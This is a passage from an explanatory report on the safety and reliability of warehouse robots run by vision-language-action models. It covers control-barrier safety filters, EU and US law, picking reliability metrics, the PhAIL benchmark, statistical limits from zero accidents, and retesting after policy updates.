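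The filter then limits how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

Here α is a positive constant that engineers set. Far from danger, h is large and may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at zero it must not fall at all. A robot that starts in a safe state and always obeys this rule therefore never leaves the safe states.

At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

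choose u to minimise |u − u_policy|², subject to the limit on h

where u_policy is the movement the policy proposes and u is the movement the robot carries out. If the proposal already obeys the limit, the filter leaves it alone.

In one dimension, the calculation is easy to do by hand. Suppose an arm moves straight towards a person who is standing still, and it has to stay at least 0.5 m away. If d is the distance between them, then h = d − 0.5. Moving towards the person at speed u makes h fall at the rate u, so the rule becomes

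u ≤ α × (d − 0.5)

The table uses α = 2 per second and a policy that keeps proposing 1.0 m/s.

| Distance to the person | h | Highest permitted speed | Speed after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 m | 1.00 | 2.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.00 m | 0.50 | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.75 m | 0.25 | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.60 m | 0.10 | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.50 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The arm slows smoothly instead of stopping abruptly, which is gentler on the load. If the policy proposes moving away from the person, the filter allows it. The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the policy is, so it holds even if every motion the policy proposes would hit the person.

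The filter depends on the cameras detecting the person. If they miss the person, the filter has no distance to use and lets the arm continue at 1.0 m/s until it hits them. If the system overestimates the distance by 0.2 m, the arm stops 0.3 m from the person instead of 0.5 m.

The filter also needs a correct model of how things move. Suppose a person 1.0 m away starts walking towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, but the filter treats them as stationary. They come within 0.5 m after about a quarter of a second and touch the arm about half a second later, even though the filter is by then making the arm retreat. A filter that included the person's speed would make the arm back away at 0.6 m/s from the start, and at 0.5 m the arm would have to retreat as fast as the person walks. This works only if there is room behind the arm and nobody is standing there.

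The model of the robot's own motion can also be wrong. With α = 10, the arm could keep moving at 1.0 m/s until it was 0.1 m from the boundary. An arm that needs 0.15 m to brake would then overshoot the boundary by 0.05 m, even if the cameras had located the person accurately.

### Two filters for vision-language-action models

A VLA doesn't output a list of obstacles, so a filter has to get one elsewhere. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built a filter called AEGIS that uses other learned models for this. A vision-language model uses the instruction and the view of the scene to identify the one object most likely to be in the way. A detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras measure its shape. Software encloses the object and the gripper in separate ellipsoids (stretched spheres) and uses the distance between the ellipsoids as h. The filter's own calculation takes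 about a third of a millisecond.

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects, with an extra object placed near the target or directly in the arm's path. They added AEGIS to Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and ran 1,600 episodes.

A filter that locates obstacles only at the start cannot account for their later movement. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, address this with a filter called KNOWS. They found that one small part of π0.5, an attention head, reliably indicates which object the policy is about to approach. KNOWS treats all the other objects it tracks as obstacles and updates their positions 20 times a second. If no movement satisfies the constraints, it commands the arm to stop.

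They also added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO. Each slides in a straight line for 1.5 seconds and then stops, moving slowly enough that a competent filter should be able to avoid it. For comparison, they tested a start-only filter, which receives the obstacle's exact starting position but never updates it. In this table, the KNOWS and start-only results are averages across the four groups of tasks.

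| Filter and obstacles | Collisions, without → with filter | Task success, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, still obstacles | 83% → 31% | 58% → 68% |
| KNOWS, still obstacles | 82% → 27% | 56% → 69% |
| Start-only filter, moving obstacles | 76% → 71% | 69% → 64% |
| KNOWS, moving obstacles | 76% → 27% | 69% → 69% |

Both filters prevented most collisions. With still obstacles they also raised the success rate, partly because an unfiltered robot may knock over an obstacle and hide the object it needs to pick up. An episode can count as successful even if it includes a collision. With moving obstacles, KNOWS completed the task without touching an obstacle in 56% of episodes, compared with 21% for the unfiltered policy.

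On the longest tasks, the AEGIS filter cut collisions from 84% to 40% of episodes, but success also fell, from 54% to 46%. Hu and colleagues observed that the filter can push the arm into positions that are rare in the policy's training data, such as unusually high ones, where the policy behaves erratically. A filter can therefore cause distribution shift even when it works correctly.

The remaining collisions show that the guarantee does not always hold in practice. AEGIS's proof assumes that the ellipsoid completely encloses the obstacle, but its software tries to remove stray readings by discarding the 20% of measured points farthest from the obstacle's centre, some of which may belong to the obstacle. Hu and colleagues list this kind of filtering as a cause of collisions, along with choosing the wrong obstacle and locating it inaccurately. Both safety filters also protect only the gripper,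 so the arm's elbow can still hit something. An appendix to the KNOWS paper describes its h as a "practical safety margin", not a formal certificate.

None of these numbers is a collision rate for a warehouse, because the researchers deliberately put obstacles in the way. No test involved a person, and KNOWS's results come entirely from simulation. Hu and colleagues also tested AEGIS on a real arm and found that it avoided obstacles that the unfiltered policy hit, but their evidence for this is mainly video.

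KNOWS has a further weakness as protection for people, because it isn't independent of the policy it corrects. It uses the policy's attention to identify the target, then removes that object from the list of obstacles. If the tracker had outlined a worker's hand and the policy mistook the hand for an item, the filter might stop protecting the hand just as the robot reached for it. The tracker might not outline the hand at all, since Park, Zhang and colleagues trained it to find objects that a robot can pick up.

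AEGIS and KNOWS both combine engineered mathematics with learned perception, so the argument about learned safety functions still applies. If people relied on either filter for their safety, its perception models would carry the safety function. Engineers could instead calculate h from safety-rated sensors and enforce the limit with a safety-rated controller, but such sensors usually can't distinguish the item the arm should touch from one it should avoid. AEGIS and KNOWS are more realistically used to protect goods and reduce protective stops, while a conventional safeguard protects people.

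### European law

The European Union permits learned safety functions but requires an outside body to assess some of them. Its Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from January 20, 2027, and replaces a 2006 directive. The regulation defines a safety function much as engineers do.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that the strictest assessment procedures, which must involve a third party, apply to six categories of product. Two of the six concern machine learning. One covers safety components sold separately "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The other covers machines with such systems built in, where the strict procedure applies only to the learned safety system, not the whole machine.

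A robot with a learned picking policy and a conventional light curtain is therefore in neither category, because the policy has no safety function. If the manufacturer replaces the light curtain with a learned person detector, the detector may fall into one of them.

It is uncertain whether a learned detector counts as "self-evolving", because the regulation doesn't define the term and most detectors stop learning before they are sold. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that the evolution takes place during training, so most machine-learning components would count. Intertek has a commercial interest in this reading, since it would mean more products to assess. The regulation gives some support to a narrower reading. It requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour that they can foresee when they put it on the market, which suggests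 that "self-evolving" refers to machines that change in use.

Even under the narrower reading, a detector that no longer learns would probably still need an outside assessment for now. Devices that detect people are on a second list, and manufacturers can assess these products themselves only if they follow harmonised standards that cover the relevant requirements. EUROGIP, a French organisation for workplace safety, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that no harmonised standards on AI are available yet under this regulation.

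The regulation's criteria for the strict list resemble the second premise of the argument for separation. A category with a serious potential risk belongs on the list if, for example, no harmonised standard covers it or existing methods of risk assessment leave some uncertainty. The EU requires an outside assessor to review products on the list rather than banning them. But the assessor has no better method than the manufacturer for showing that a learned detector rarely misses people.

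The regulation also requires that control systems with self-evolving behaviour not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and that it be possible to correct the machine at all times. Software-based safety systems must be able to record data about their safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. The easiest way to keep a learned policy inside a defined space is probably a fixed boundary enforced by a conventional controller, so in practice the first requirement favours separating the safety function from the learned policy.

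These duties also apply to a company that builds robots for its own use, because the regulation counts it as a manufacturer if it puts them into service. Amazon would therefore have a manufacturer's duties for new robots that it built and started using in Hamburg after the regulation begins to apply, even if it never sold one.

Before the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a learned safety component in a machine would also have had to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) identifies the final act as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on July 27, 2026. EUROGIP explains that the regulation moves machinery to a different section of an annex to the AI Act, so the AI Act's technical requirements no longer apply to machinery directly.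 The European Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation by August 2, 2028.

The Machinery Regulation therefore applies for about 18 months without these additions. Its own safety requirements are in force throughout, and manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show compliance with them. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, a German body for workplace safety and standards, reports that the change for machinery came at short notice and was contentious for a long time. Whether the change weakens workers' protection depends on requirements that the Commission has yet to adopt.

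The same amendment narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. An AI system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A system intended solely for automation or better performance doesn't qualify, so an ordinary picking policy isn't a safety component. A provider could try to keep a collision filter outside the definition by describing it purely as a way to complete more picks, but it would then be hard to justify counting the filter as protection for people in the machine's risk assessment.

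### United States law

The United States requires no comparable approval before sale. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots. It relies on general rules, such as those on machine guarding and lockout, and on employers' duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. These rules don't ban learned safety functions, but an employer who uses one still has this duty.

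Morgan Lewis' *Using AI to Improve Safety* (2026) concludes that if an AI system failed to flag a hazard, such as the unusual use of a crane at a warehouse, the employer couldn't credibly blame the missing alert. The law firm also warns that employers who treat an AI risk score as decisive may have to explain in court why nobody overrode it. This is legal advice, not a court ruling, and it concerns software that warns about hazards rather than software that stops robots, but the same reasoning would probably apply to a detector that missed a worker.

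Voluntary standards fill part of the gap. EHS Today reports that Part 2 of R15.08, the American standard for industrial mobile robots, now calls for a risk assessment at each site before installation and makes this a duty of the warehouses that use the robots too. The article also recommends asking vendors which performance level their safety system meets and what happens when the AI is wrong or unavailable. American buyers have good reason to get the answers in writing, because no outside body is required to check those answers before the robot starts work.

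## Measuring reliability and proving safety

A buyer who asks how reliable a warehouse robot is may be given its success rate, speed or uptime, and a robot can do well on one of these and badly on another. *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of 582 papers on these models, found that 57.9% used success rate as their only main metric and only 16.7% gave confidence intervals or a similar measure of uncertainty. Safety is harder to measure because a robot may run for years without a serious accident.

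### Four measures of the same robot

| Measure | Calculation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | Successful attempts ÷ all attempts | Work the robot declined |
| Share of assigned work completed | Completed requests ÷ assigned requests | Work that software screened out beforehand |
| Units per hour | Items handled ÷ hours | What happened to the other items |
| MTBF/A | Operating time ÷ number of failures and assists | How much work the robot did in that time |

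MTBF/A stands for *mean time between failures or assists*, where an assist is any help from a person.

Vulcan Pick succeeded in 91% of attempted extractions but completed only 71% of assigned requests. Measuring units per hour can also obscure failures. Amazon's stowing robot came close to human speed even though 14% of its attempts failed, because most failures delayed it by only a few seconds.

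MTBF/A depends on what counts as a failure. At about 260 attempts an hour, the stowing robot has an unsuccessful attempt every 1.6 minutes but a defect only every 4.8 minutes. If workers collected fallen items once an hour and the robot needed no other help, it would run for an hour between assists. Slower robots also score better on MTBF/A. A robot that works at half the speed with the same success rate goes twice as long between failures but handles the same number of items in that time, so a buyer should also ask how many items the robot handles between assists.

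A robot with high availability can still need help often. Automation World reported in July 2025 that Digit had achieved 98–100% availability, which usually means the share of scheduled time a machine is able to work. A robot that stops once an hour and takes a minute to restart is available about 98% of the time, but Nomagic's chief scientist says that needing a person once an hour often makes a robot uneconomic.

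### Why estimates for warehouse picking differ

Based on interviews with roboticists, Rivière and Denain estimated in February 2026 that reliability in warehouse deployments such as Vulcan and Stretch was "over 99%, possibly 99.9%". Vulcan Pick failed in 9% of its attempts, which is nine times the failure rate at 99% reliability and about 90 times the rate at 99.9%.

Differences between the tasks probably explain some of the gap. Stretch unloads cartons, which have large flat faces, and it can take whichever carton is easiest to reach. Vulcan Pick must remove a particular item from a crowded compartment. But task difficulty doesn't explain the whole gap. Robin can also choose any parcel in the heap, and it succeeded in about 94% of the picks in the test data that Li and colleagues used in 2023. In Amazon's 2025 test of Robin's successor software, missed and multiple picks still made up about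 2.7% of the total.

Vulcan may also have improved. Amazon's figures end in March 2025, almost a year before the estimate, and Rivière and Denain note that Vulcan was officially still in beta then. Cutting failures ninefold in a year is possible, but Amazon doesn't appear to have published evidence of it.

Differences in how companies define reliability could explain even more of the variation in their figures. Brightpick's *How Reliable Is Robotic Picking in Real Warehouse Operations?* describes the reliability of the whole system, which combines AI, automated fallbacks and human help to reach "100% operational success". By that standard, a robot could pass a third of its work to people and still score 100%. Nomagic's chief executive, Kacper Nowicki, told Kahn that 99.9% reliability is "the cost of being allowed in the building", a figure that also covers the whole system rather than the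 VLA alone.

Vulcan Pick's success rate in Amazon's own data depends on which failures are counted. In 5,157 attempted extractions, Park and colleagues recorded 43 items that were wrong, damaged or dropped outside the conveyor. Counting only these failures would give a success rate of 99.2%. Counting multiple picks as failures too lowers it to 96.8%, and including missed picks gives the published 91%.

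We can't tell whether the roboticists had such a definition in mind, because Rivière and Denain don't name them or say what they counted as an attempt or a failure. They also describe the cases Vulcan can't handle as rare, which is hard to reconcile with Vulcan Pick finding no plan for 19% of requests. For this type of picking, Amazon's counts are much stronger evidence than the interviews, because people checked the attempts one by one. The higher estimate may well be right for cartons, or for systems that count a pick as successful even if a person helped.

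### PhAIL's test of four policies

The most careful public comparison of VLAs on a picking task is *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), from the company Positronic Robotics. It tested four policies on the same arm, a Franka FR3 with a two-fingered gripper, which moved wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one tote to another. All four policies learned from the same 449 demonstrations, about 13 hours of data. The results cover about 990 episodes, including 396 reference runs in which a person steered the arm. Software chose at random which policy ran next, and the operator didn't know which one it was.

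Arkhangelskiy recorded how long each item took instead of only whether the robot moved it. If an item ended up somewhere the robot couldn't recover it from, its completion time counted as infinite. A run that merely hit the time limit counted as unfinished, because the robot might have succeeded with more time.

These times give a curve, F(t), the share of items the robot has moved within t seconds. Arkhangelskiy derives the other measures from this curve, including

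MTBF/A = average time per item ÷ (1 − F(τ))

where τ is the time limit, and the average counts every item still unmoved at the limit as taking exactly τ. Suppose the limit is 240 seconds, the average is 120 seconds and the robot fails to move 40% of the items in time. It then has one failure per 2.5 items, or one every 300 seconds.

In this formula, each unmoved item adds the full time limit to the total, so the result can never be lower than the limit. A robot that never moved would score 240 ÷ 1 = 240 seconds, or four minutes. *Introducing PhAIL*, Positronic's launch announcement, gives values from 2.7 to 4.0 minutes, so some must come from a different calculation or a shorter limit. Arkhangelskiy also shows that a longer limit raises MTBF/A but lowers units per hour, so the choice of limit can change which policy looks better.

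The average times in this table come from Arkhangelskiy. The other figures come from the launch announcement, which may cover a slightly different set of runs.

| | Average time per item | Units per hour | Items moved in time | MTBF/A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person steering the arm | 10.5 s | 330 | 100% | |
| π0.5 | 77.7 s | 64 | 48.5% | 4.0 min |
| GR00T N1.6 (NVIDIA) | 77.2 s | 60 | 47.7% | 3.9 min |
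| ACT | 100.9 s | 44 | 35.0% | 3.6 min |
| SmolVLA | 165.8 s | 18 | 10.8% | 2.7 min |

The best policies took about seven times as long per item as the person steering the same arm. That person moved only about five times as many units per hour, probably because the hourly measure doesn't count the full four minutes for a lost item. A person working by hand moved 1,331 items an hour, about 20 times as many as π0.5.

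GR00T has the shortest average time. π0.5 ranks first when each object type counts equally and performance is measured against the human's time on that object. ACT is the most likely to beat the human's time on a single item because it has more quick successes, although it moves fewer items overall. A buyer could reasonably pick any of the three, depending on which ranking they saw.

### How many trials a comparison needs

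Seven successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%. Estimating a rate near 50% to within five percentage points takes about 380 trials. Most of the vision-language-action (VLA) papers that Arkhangelskiy surveyed used 10 to 20 trials per task.

Comparing two similar policies takes even more trials. Arkhangelskiy states that an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in success rate requires 600 to 1,500 paired trials for each type of object. The paper's formula gives about 310 to 780 pairs, so the published range seems to count both trials in each pair.

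Comparing the whole time curves took far fewer trials, because a curve holds more information than a pass-or-fail result. With 25 to 30 trials per policy and object, this test usually distinguished ACT from GR00T and from π0.5. It couldn't distinguish GR00T from π0.5, which Arkhangelskiy estimates would take about 45 trials. The test only shows that two policies behave differently, so a buyer still has to decide whether quick successes matter more than finishing the job.

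Running more trials doesn't make a comparison fair if the test conditions favour one policy. When the external camera stood on the opposite side from the destination tote, the other tote partly blocked its view, and GR00T's completion rate fell from 57.8% to 35.6%, while π0.5's fell only from 51.1% to 45.0%. A laboratory that used only one camera arrangement would have ranked the two policies in the opposite order from a laboratory that used only the other.

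PhAIL is a laboratory test with one arm and four types of object, all in the training data. Arkhangelskiy used each policy's standard training recipe, so the results may understate what a company could achieve by tuning a policy for one job. The totes had no elastic bands or narrow compartments.

No bystanders took part in the tests that *Introducing PhAIL* reports. The operator could trigger a safety stop, but the paper's examples of these stops are a robot trying to put one tote inside another and a robot pushing totes off the table. The paper gives two different rates for these stops, which for SmolVLA are 12.2% and 18.6% of episodes. Neither rate measures how often the robot would have endangered somebody.

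### Working out a limit from zero accidents

A robot that fails in 9% of attempts produces plenty of failures to count, but its record may contain no dangerous ones. That absence doesn't prove that the rate of dangerous failures is zero.

If dangerous failures happen at random at a steady rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is

e^(−r × n)

When r × n equals 3, this chance is about 5%. So if nothing has happened in n hours, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

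Agility's robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours, according to Claims Journal. Agility doesn't appear to have published a count of dangerous failures, but suppose there were none. The upper bound on the failure rate would then be 3 ÷ 65,000, or about one dangerous failure every 21,700 hours. A fleet of 100 robots working 20 hours a day would reach that many hours in about 11 days. The true rate could be far lower, but these hours alone aren't enough to establish that.

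Safety functions have to meet much stricter limits. The standard ISO 13849-1 defines five *performance levels*, each with a maximum average rate of dangerous failure. The last column of this table applies the rule of three to each level's limit.

| Performance level | Less than one dangerous failure per | Event-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10,000 hours | 30,000 |
| b | 100,000 hours | 300,000 |
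| c | about 330,000 hours | 1 million |
| d | 1 million hours | 3 million |
| e | 10 million hours | 30 million |

Demonstrating level d would take the fleet of 100 about four years, or 3 million hours of operation, without a dangerous failure. One failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. Robots that only just met the target would have a 5% chance of getting through 3 million hours without a failure, and even robots ten times better would have only a 74% chance.

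For a conventional stop circuit, engineers instead calculate the failure rate from the known failure rates of its parts, how often it tests itself, and whether it has a second channel. Suppose each of two channels fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and a daily test finds any failure. Separate faults would disable both channels between two tests about once in 400 million hours. But if 2% of the failures have a shared cause, such as water in the control cabinet, both channels would fail together about once in 5 million hours, and the circuit would meet level d but not level e.

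The calculation works because parts break in known ways. Tables of parts don't include a learned detector's miss rate, so the dispute over learned safety functions is largely about testing.

### Why hours behind barriers say little about shared floors

The rule of three is valid only if future hours are like past ones. Agility's 65,000 hours don't meet that condition for Digit 5, because the earlier models worked behind barriers and rarely had to stop for a passer-by.

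Counting encounters makes more sense. If 60 people an hour had walked past those robots on a shared floor, 65,000 hours would have included 3.9 million encounters. A record without a collision would put the upper bound at one collision per 1.3 million encounters. If the robots encounter hardly anyone, the rule gives no useful limit, however many hours they have run.

### Why a failure rate is not an injury rate

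A safety function's rating describes how often the function fails, but whether anyone gets hurt also depends on who is nearby when it does. Suppose a stop function fails once in a million hours and a daily test finds the fault after 12 hours on average. If 60 people pass the robot every hour, about 720 would walk past it while it couldn't stop for them. If the robot were behind a fence with a gate opened once a day, perhaps one person or nobody would encounter it before the fault was found.

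People can also get hurt while every safety function works, for example if a parcel falls on them.

An injury rate is the number of injuries divided by the time people spend near the robots, and that time is usually missing. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020* reports that the claims cost more than $8.3 million, 91% of it from injuries that kept people off work. These figures help estimate the cost of an injury, but not the likelihood of one per hour spent near a robot.

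### Other evidence besides operating hours

Engineers can't run every new robot for three million hours before it works near people, so they have to use other evidence to argue that it is safe.

Testers can also cause faults on purpose, which is called *fault injection*. They might unplug a camera, freeze a sensor's reading, delay a message or enter the wrong weight for a load, then check that the robot reaches a safe state in time. If a camera cable fails once in 10,000 hours, observing 100 failures in normal work would take about a million hours, but a tester can unplug it 100 times in a day.

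If the robot stops correctly all 100 times, the chance of a wrong response is at most about 3%, by the rule of three. Multiplying this by the cable's failure rate gives at most one dangerous failure in about 330,000 hours from this cause. About 300 correct stops with no failures would lower that limit to one in a million hours. But the tests cover only faults that somebody has thought of, and a robot's response to an unplugged camera is a poor predictor of its response to a greasy lens.

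Simulation can cover far more situations, such as a person stepping out from behind a pallet at a thousand angles and speeds, but the results may not carry over to a real robot. *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that leading models now exceed 98% on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks, while strong recent models score around 40–55% on RoboCasa, a harder set. Another simulator, SimplerEnv, predicted real performance well on the two robot set-ups that its builders had matched it to, but failed to predict the results of recent general-purpose VLAs.

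A simulator is better at finding failures than at proving there are none. Engineers can search it for the worst cases and then repeat those cases with a real robot and a dummy. It also helps to know which abilities a failed task required. NVIDIA labels each of the 120 tasks in its RoboLab-120 benchmark with these abilities, such as recognising colours or following spatial instructions. These are tabletop picking tasks, though, and good scores on them wouldn't show that a robot is safe around people.

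A company can also start with a single station, so that early problems affect only a few orders. Amazon first installed Vulcan Pick at one station with one picking system and added a second picking system four months later. Park and colleagues report that the early problems included calibration errors, interrupted communication between programs, and damaged suction cups.

The smaller a deployment stage is, the less it can show about rare accidents. Amazon's week-long trial in *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* had about 17,000 attempts. If a trial of that size produced no serious accidents, the true rate could still be as high as one in about 5,700 attempts. At that rate, a fleet making a million attempts a day would have about 176 serious accidents a day. Expanding in several steps, with a pause after each, is therefore safer than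 going straight from one station to the whole fleet.

Near misses provide earlier warning than injuries because they are much more common. But if reports fall from ten a month to two, the floor may have become safer, or workers may have stopped filling in the form. Automatic records are more dependable. A robot can log every time it detects a person closer than the calculated stopping distance while the arm is still moving. A separate camera in the building could catch some of the people the robot misses.

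A *safety case* is a structured argument, based on this evidence, that a particular robot is safe enough for a particular use. The main claim might be that the robot won't seriously injure anyone on this floor. That claim depends on narrower ones: that the sensors detect people in time, that the arm stops within the calculated distance, that the load stays in the grip during the stop, and that nobody can enter from an unmonitored side. Each needs its own evidence, such as measured stopping distances with the heaviest load.

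The main advantage of a safety case is that it shows where evidence is missing. A vendor may have excellent evidence for the robot's stop and none for its grip, which a single rating for the controller would hide. However, the people who write a safety case usually want the robot to pass, so they may overlook evidence against it. An independent reviewer should therefore try to break the argument, and the company should state in advance which observations would make it withdraw the claim, such as a single collision with a person the sensors had missed.

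### After an update

Evidence that a robot is reliable and safe applies to the version that was tested, and companies update learned policies often. Retraining can make a policy worse at tasks it used to do well, so testing only for the failure that the update was meant to fix isn't enough.

The other tests engineers must repeat after a policy update depend on which parts of the safety case rely on the policy. If a safety-rated controller limits the arm's speed and reach regardless of what the policy commands, the evidence for those limits still holds after an update to the picking policy, provided the engineers confirm that the controller's software and settings haven't changed. They still have to check whether the new policy drops more items, triggers more protective stops or requires people to enter the cell more often. If it now picks heavier or longer goods, they also have to recalculate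 the stopping distance.

An update to a learned person detector matters much more when people depend on the detector for their safety. The old detector's record of finding people no longer applies directly, because the new one may miss people whom the old one found. Engineers can compare the two on stored images and run them side by side without letting the new one control the robot. They also need to test on new images, because a detector can improve on a familiar test set and get worse elsewhere.

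Ordinary reliability is quick to retest. If an update raises the share of attempts that end with an item on the floor from 1% to 1.5%, engineers need about 7,700 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. At 260 attempts an hour, one robot needs about 30 hours for each version. Checking that a rare injury hasn't become twice as likely could take longer than the robot's working life.

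A serious objection to requiring three million event-free hours for every update is that a fleet of 100 robots would take four years to complete them, so companies would rarely release fixes. The delay could also hurt people. If a known bug makes a robot drop one parcel a week onto a walkway, about 13 more would fall during three months of retesting.

The objection is right about full retesting, but it doesn't justify skipping tests. While the engineers work on the bug, the company can slow the robot down, stop it from handling heavy parcels or close the walkway, since these changes need little new evidence. It can then install the new policy on a few robots first and keep the old version ready to restore. The engineers can focus retesting on the skills closest to the change and test a random sample of everything else.

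Deciding what counts as a small change is harder, because training on even 50 new demonstrations may alter unrelated movements. This is a strong practical reason to enforce safety limits outside the policy. The company can then update the policy every week without having to prove each time that the new version won't hit anyone.

Nowicki and Wulfmeier expect stronger models to make parts of Nomagic's conventional software unnecessary over time. This software also enforces safety limits, so removing part of it could be a much bigger change than updating the VLA inside it. Nomagic would first have to show that nobody's safety depends on that part, and a year of excellent picking results wouldn't prove that.
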